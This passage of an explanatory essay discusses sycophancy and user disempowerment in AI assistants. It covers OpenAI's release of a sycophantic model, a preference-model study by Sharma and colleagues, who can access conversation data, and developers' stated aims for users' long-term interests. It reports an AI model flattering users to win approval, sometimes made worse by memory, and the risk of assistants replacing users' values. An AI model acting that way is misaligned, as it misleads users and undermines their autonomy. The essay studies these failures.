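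OpenAI's checks did not stop the release of the sycophantic model. The model did well on standard tests, and users who compared it with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers did not know the users, yet they noticed something that the users' approval had not revealed. OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened in general.

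Training on human judgements does not always have this result. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (a model that predicts which answers people prefer) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that tended to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the full set. The model did not favour disempowering answers the way users seem to, but it did not reliably select against them either.

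### Who can study real conversations

Most of this evidence comes from companies studying their own products. OpenAI employees analysed ChatGPT's usage and helped run the trial with MIT. Anthropic employees led the study of Claude and used Claude to rate the conversations. Both companies published findings unfavourable to themselves, which is a reason to take the work seriously, but outsiders cannot tell which questions they decided not to ask. Sharma and colleagues released their instructions for rating conversations, so another developer could repeat the study, but an independent researcher would still need access to the conversations.

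Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's usage, but they worked through Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool. Data donation gives researchers more independence, but the samples are small and made up of volunteers. Researchers also know who the participants are and could interview them, an advantage that neither company's analysis of usage fully exploited. They could show a participant the 32 notes that ChatGPT has stored about them, ask which are true, and ask again in a year.

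### What developers say they are aiming at

Both companies say that an assistant should do more than win its user's approval. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave and why. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to work out what the user ultimately hopes to achieve. Claude should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but a person who has said they want to improve their skills may not endorse relying on Claude in this way.

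OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI wants its assistant to help people pursue their own goals and to act as a sounding board instead of a source of praise. OpenAI also added guidance that the assistant should respect users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself.

An assistant's best evidence is about what the user wants right now. It has the user's request, earlier conversations may clarify what the user means, and the user can object if the answer is wrong. Memory helps the assistant identify these immediate wishes, and OpenAI's tests are a fair measure of progress at this.

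To learn what serves a user's long-term interests, an assistant would need to know how its advice turned out. If it helps someone decide to leave a job, it would need to know things like their income, health and mood a year later, which users rarely report. It would also need some idea of how they would have fared if they had stayed, which nobody can observe. Records of many similar people could help, as could asking the user some months later, but the original conversation alone contains almost no evidence of how the advice turned out.

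Anthropic's constitution relies partly on what people already know about being a good presence in someone's life. It treats flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of real care. Mill distrusted general presumptions of this kind, but these are sensible, and an assistant can follow them without first learning what is good for a particular user. They are less useful when they conflict. For example, an honest and accurate remark about a user's only close friend might leave the user more isolated.

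Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI may disempower users if it replaces their values with its own, even with good intentions. They suggest that assistants that remember a user's values could reduce this risk. Such an assistant would have to distinguish values from passing wishes and let users correct what it remembers.

A long history would be most useful for judging how much a user relies on an assistant. Anthropic says that its safeguards mainly examine single exchanges and can miss patterns that develop over time. One question about whether to shower or eat first is very weak evidence of reliance, but an assistant has good reason to raise the subject if someone asks such questions every morning for months and writes that they cannot decide anything alone.

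The interaction history still would not show whether the user, on reflection, endorses relying on the assistant. A man with a brain injury may have chosen to let an assistant organise his mornings so that he can live alone, and may be right to. Another user with the same history may have slipped into the habit and hate it. The assistant could ask, but someone anxious about losing its help may say they are happy with the arrangement. Their answer would be better evidence if they had recently managed a week without the assistant, and better still if they had also discussed it with someone who knows how they lived before they started using it.
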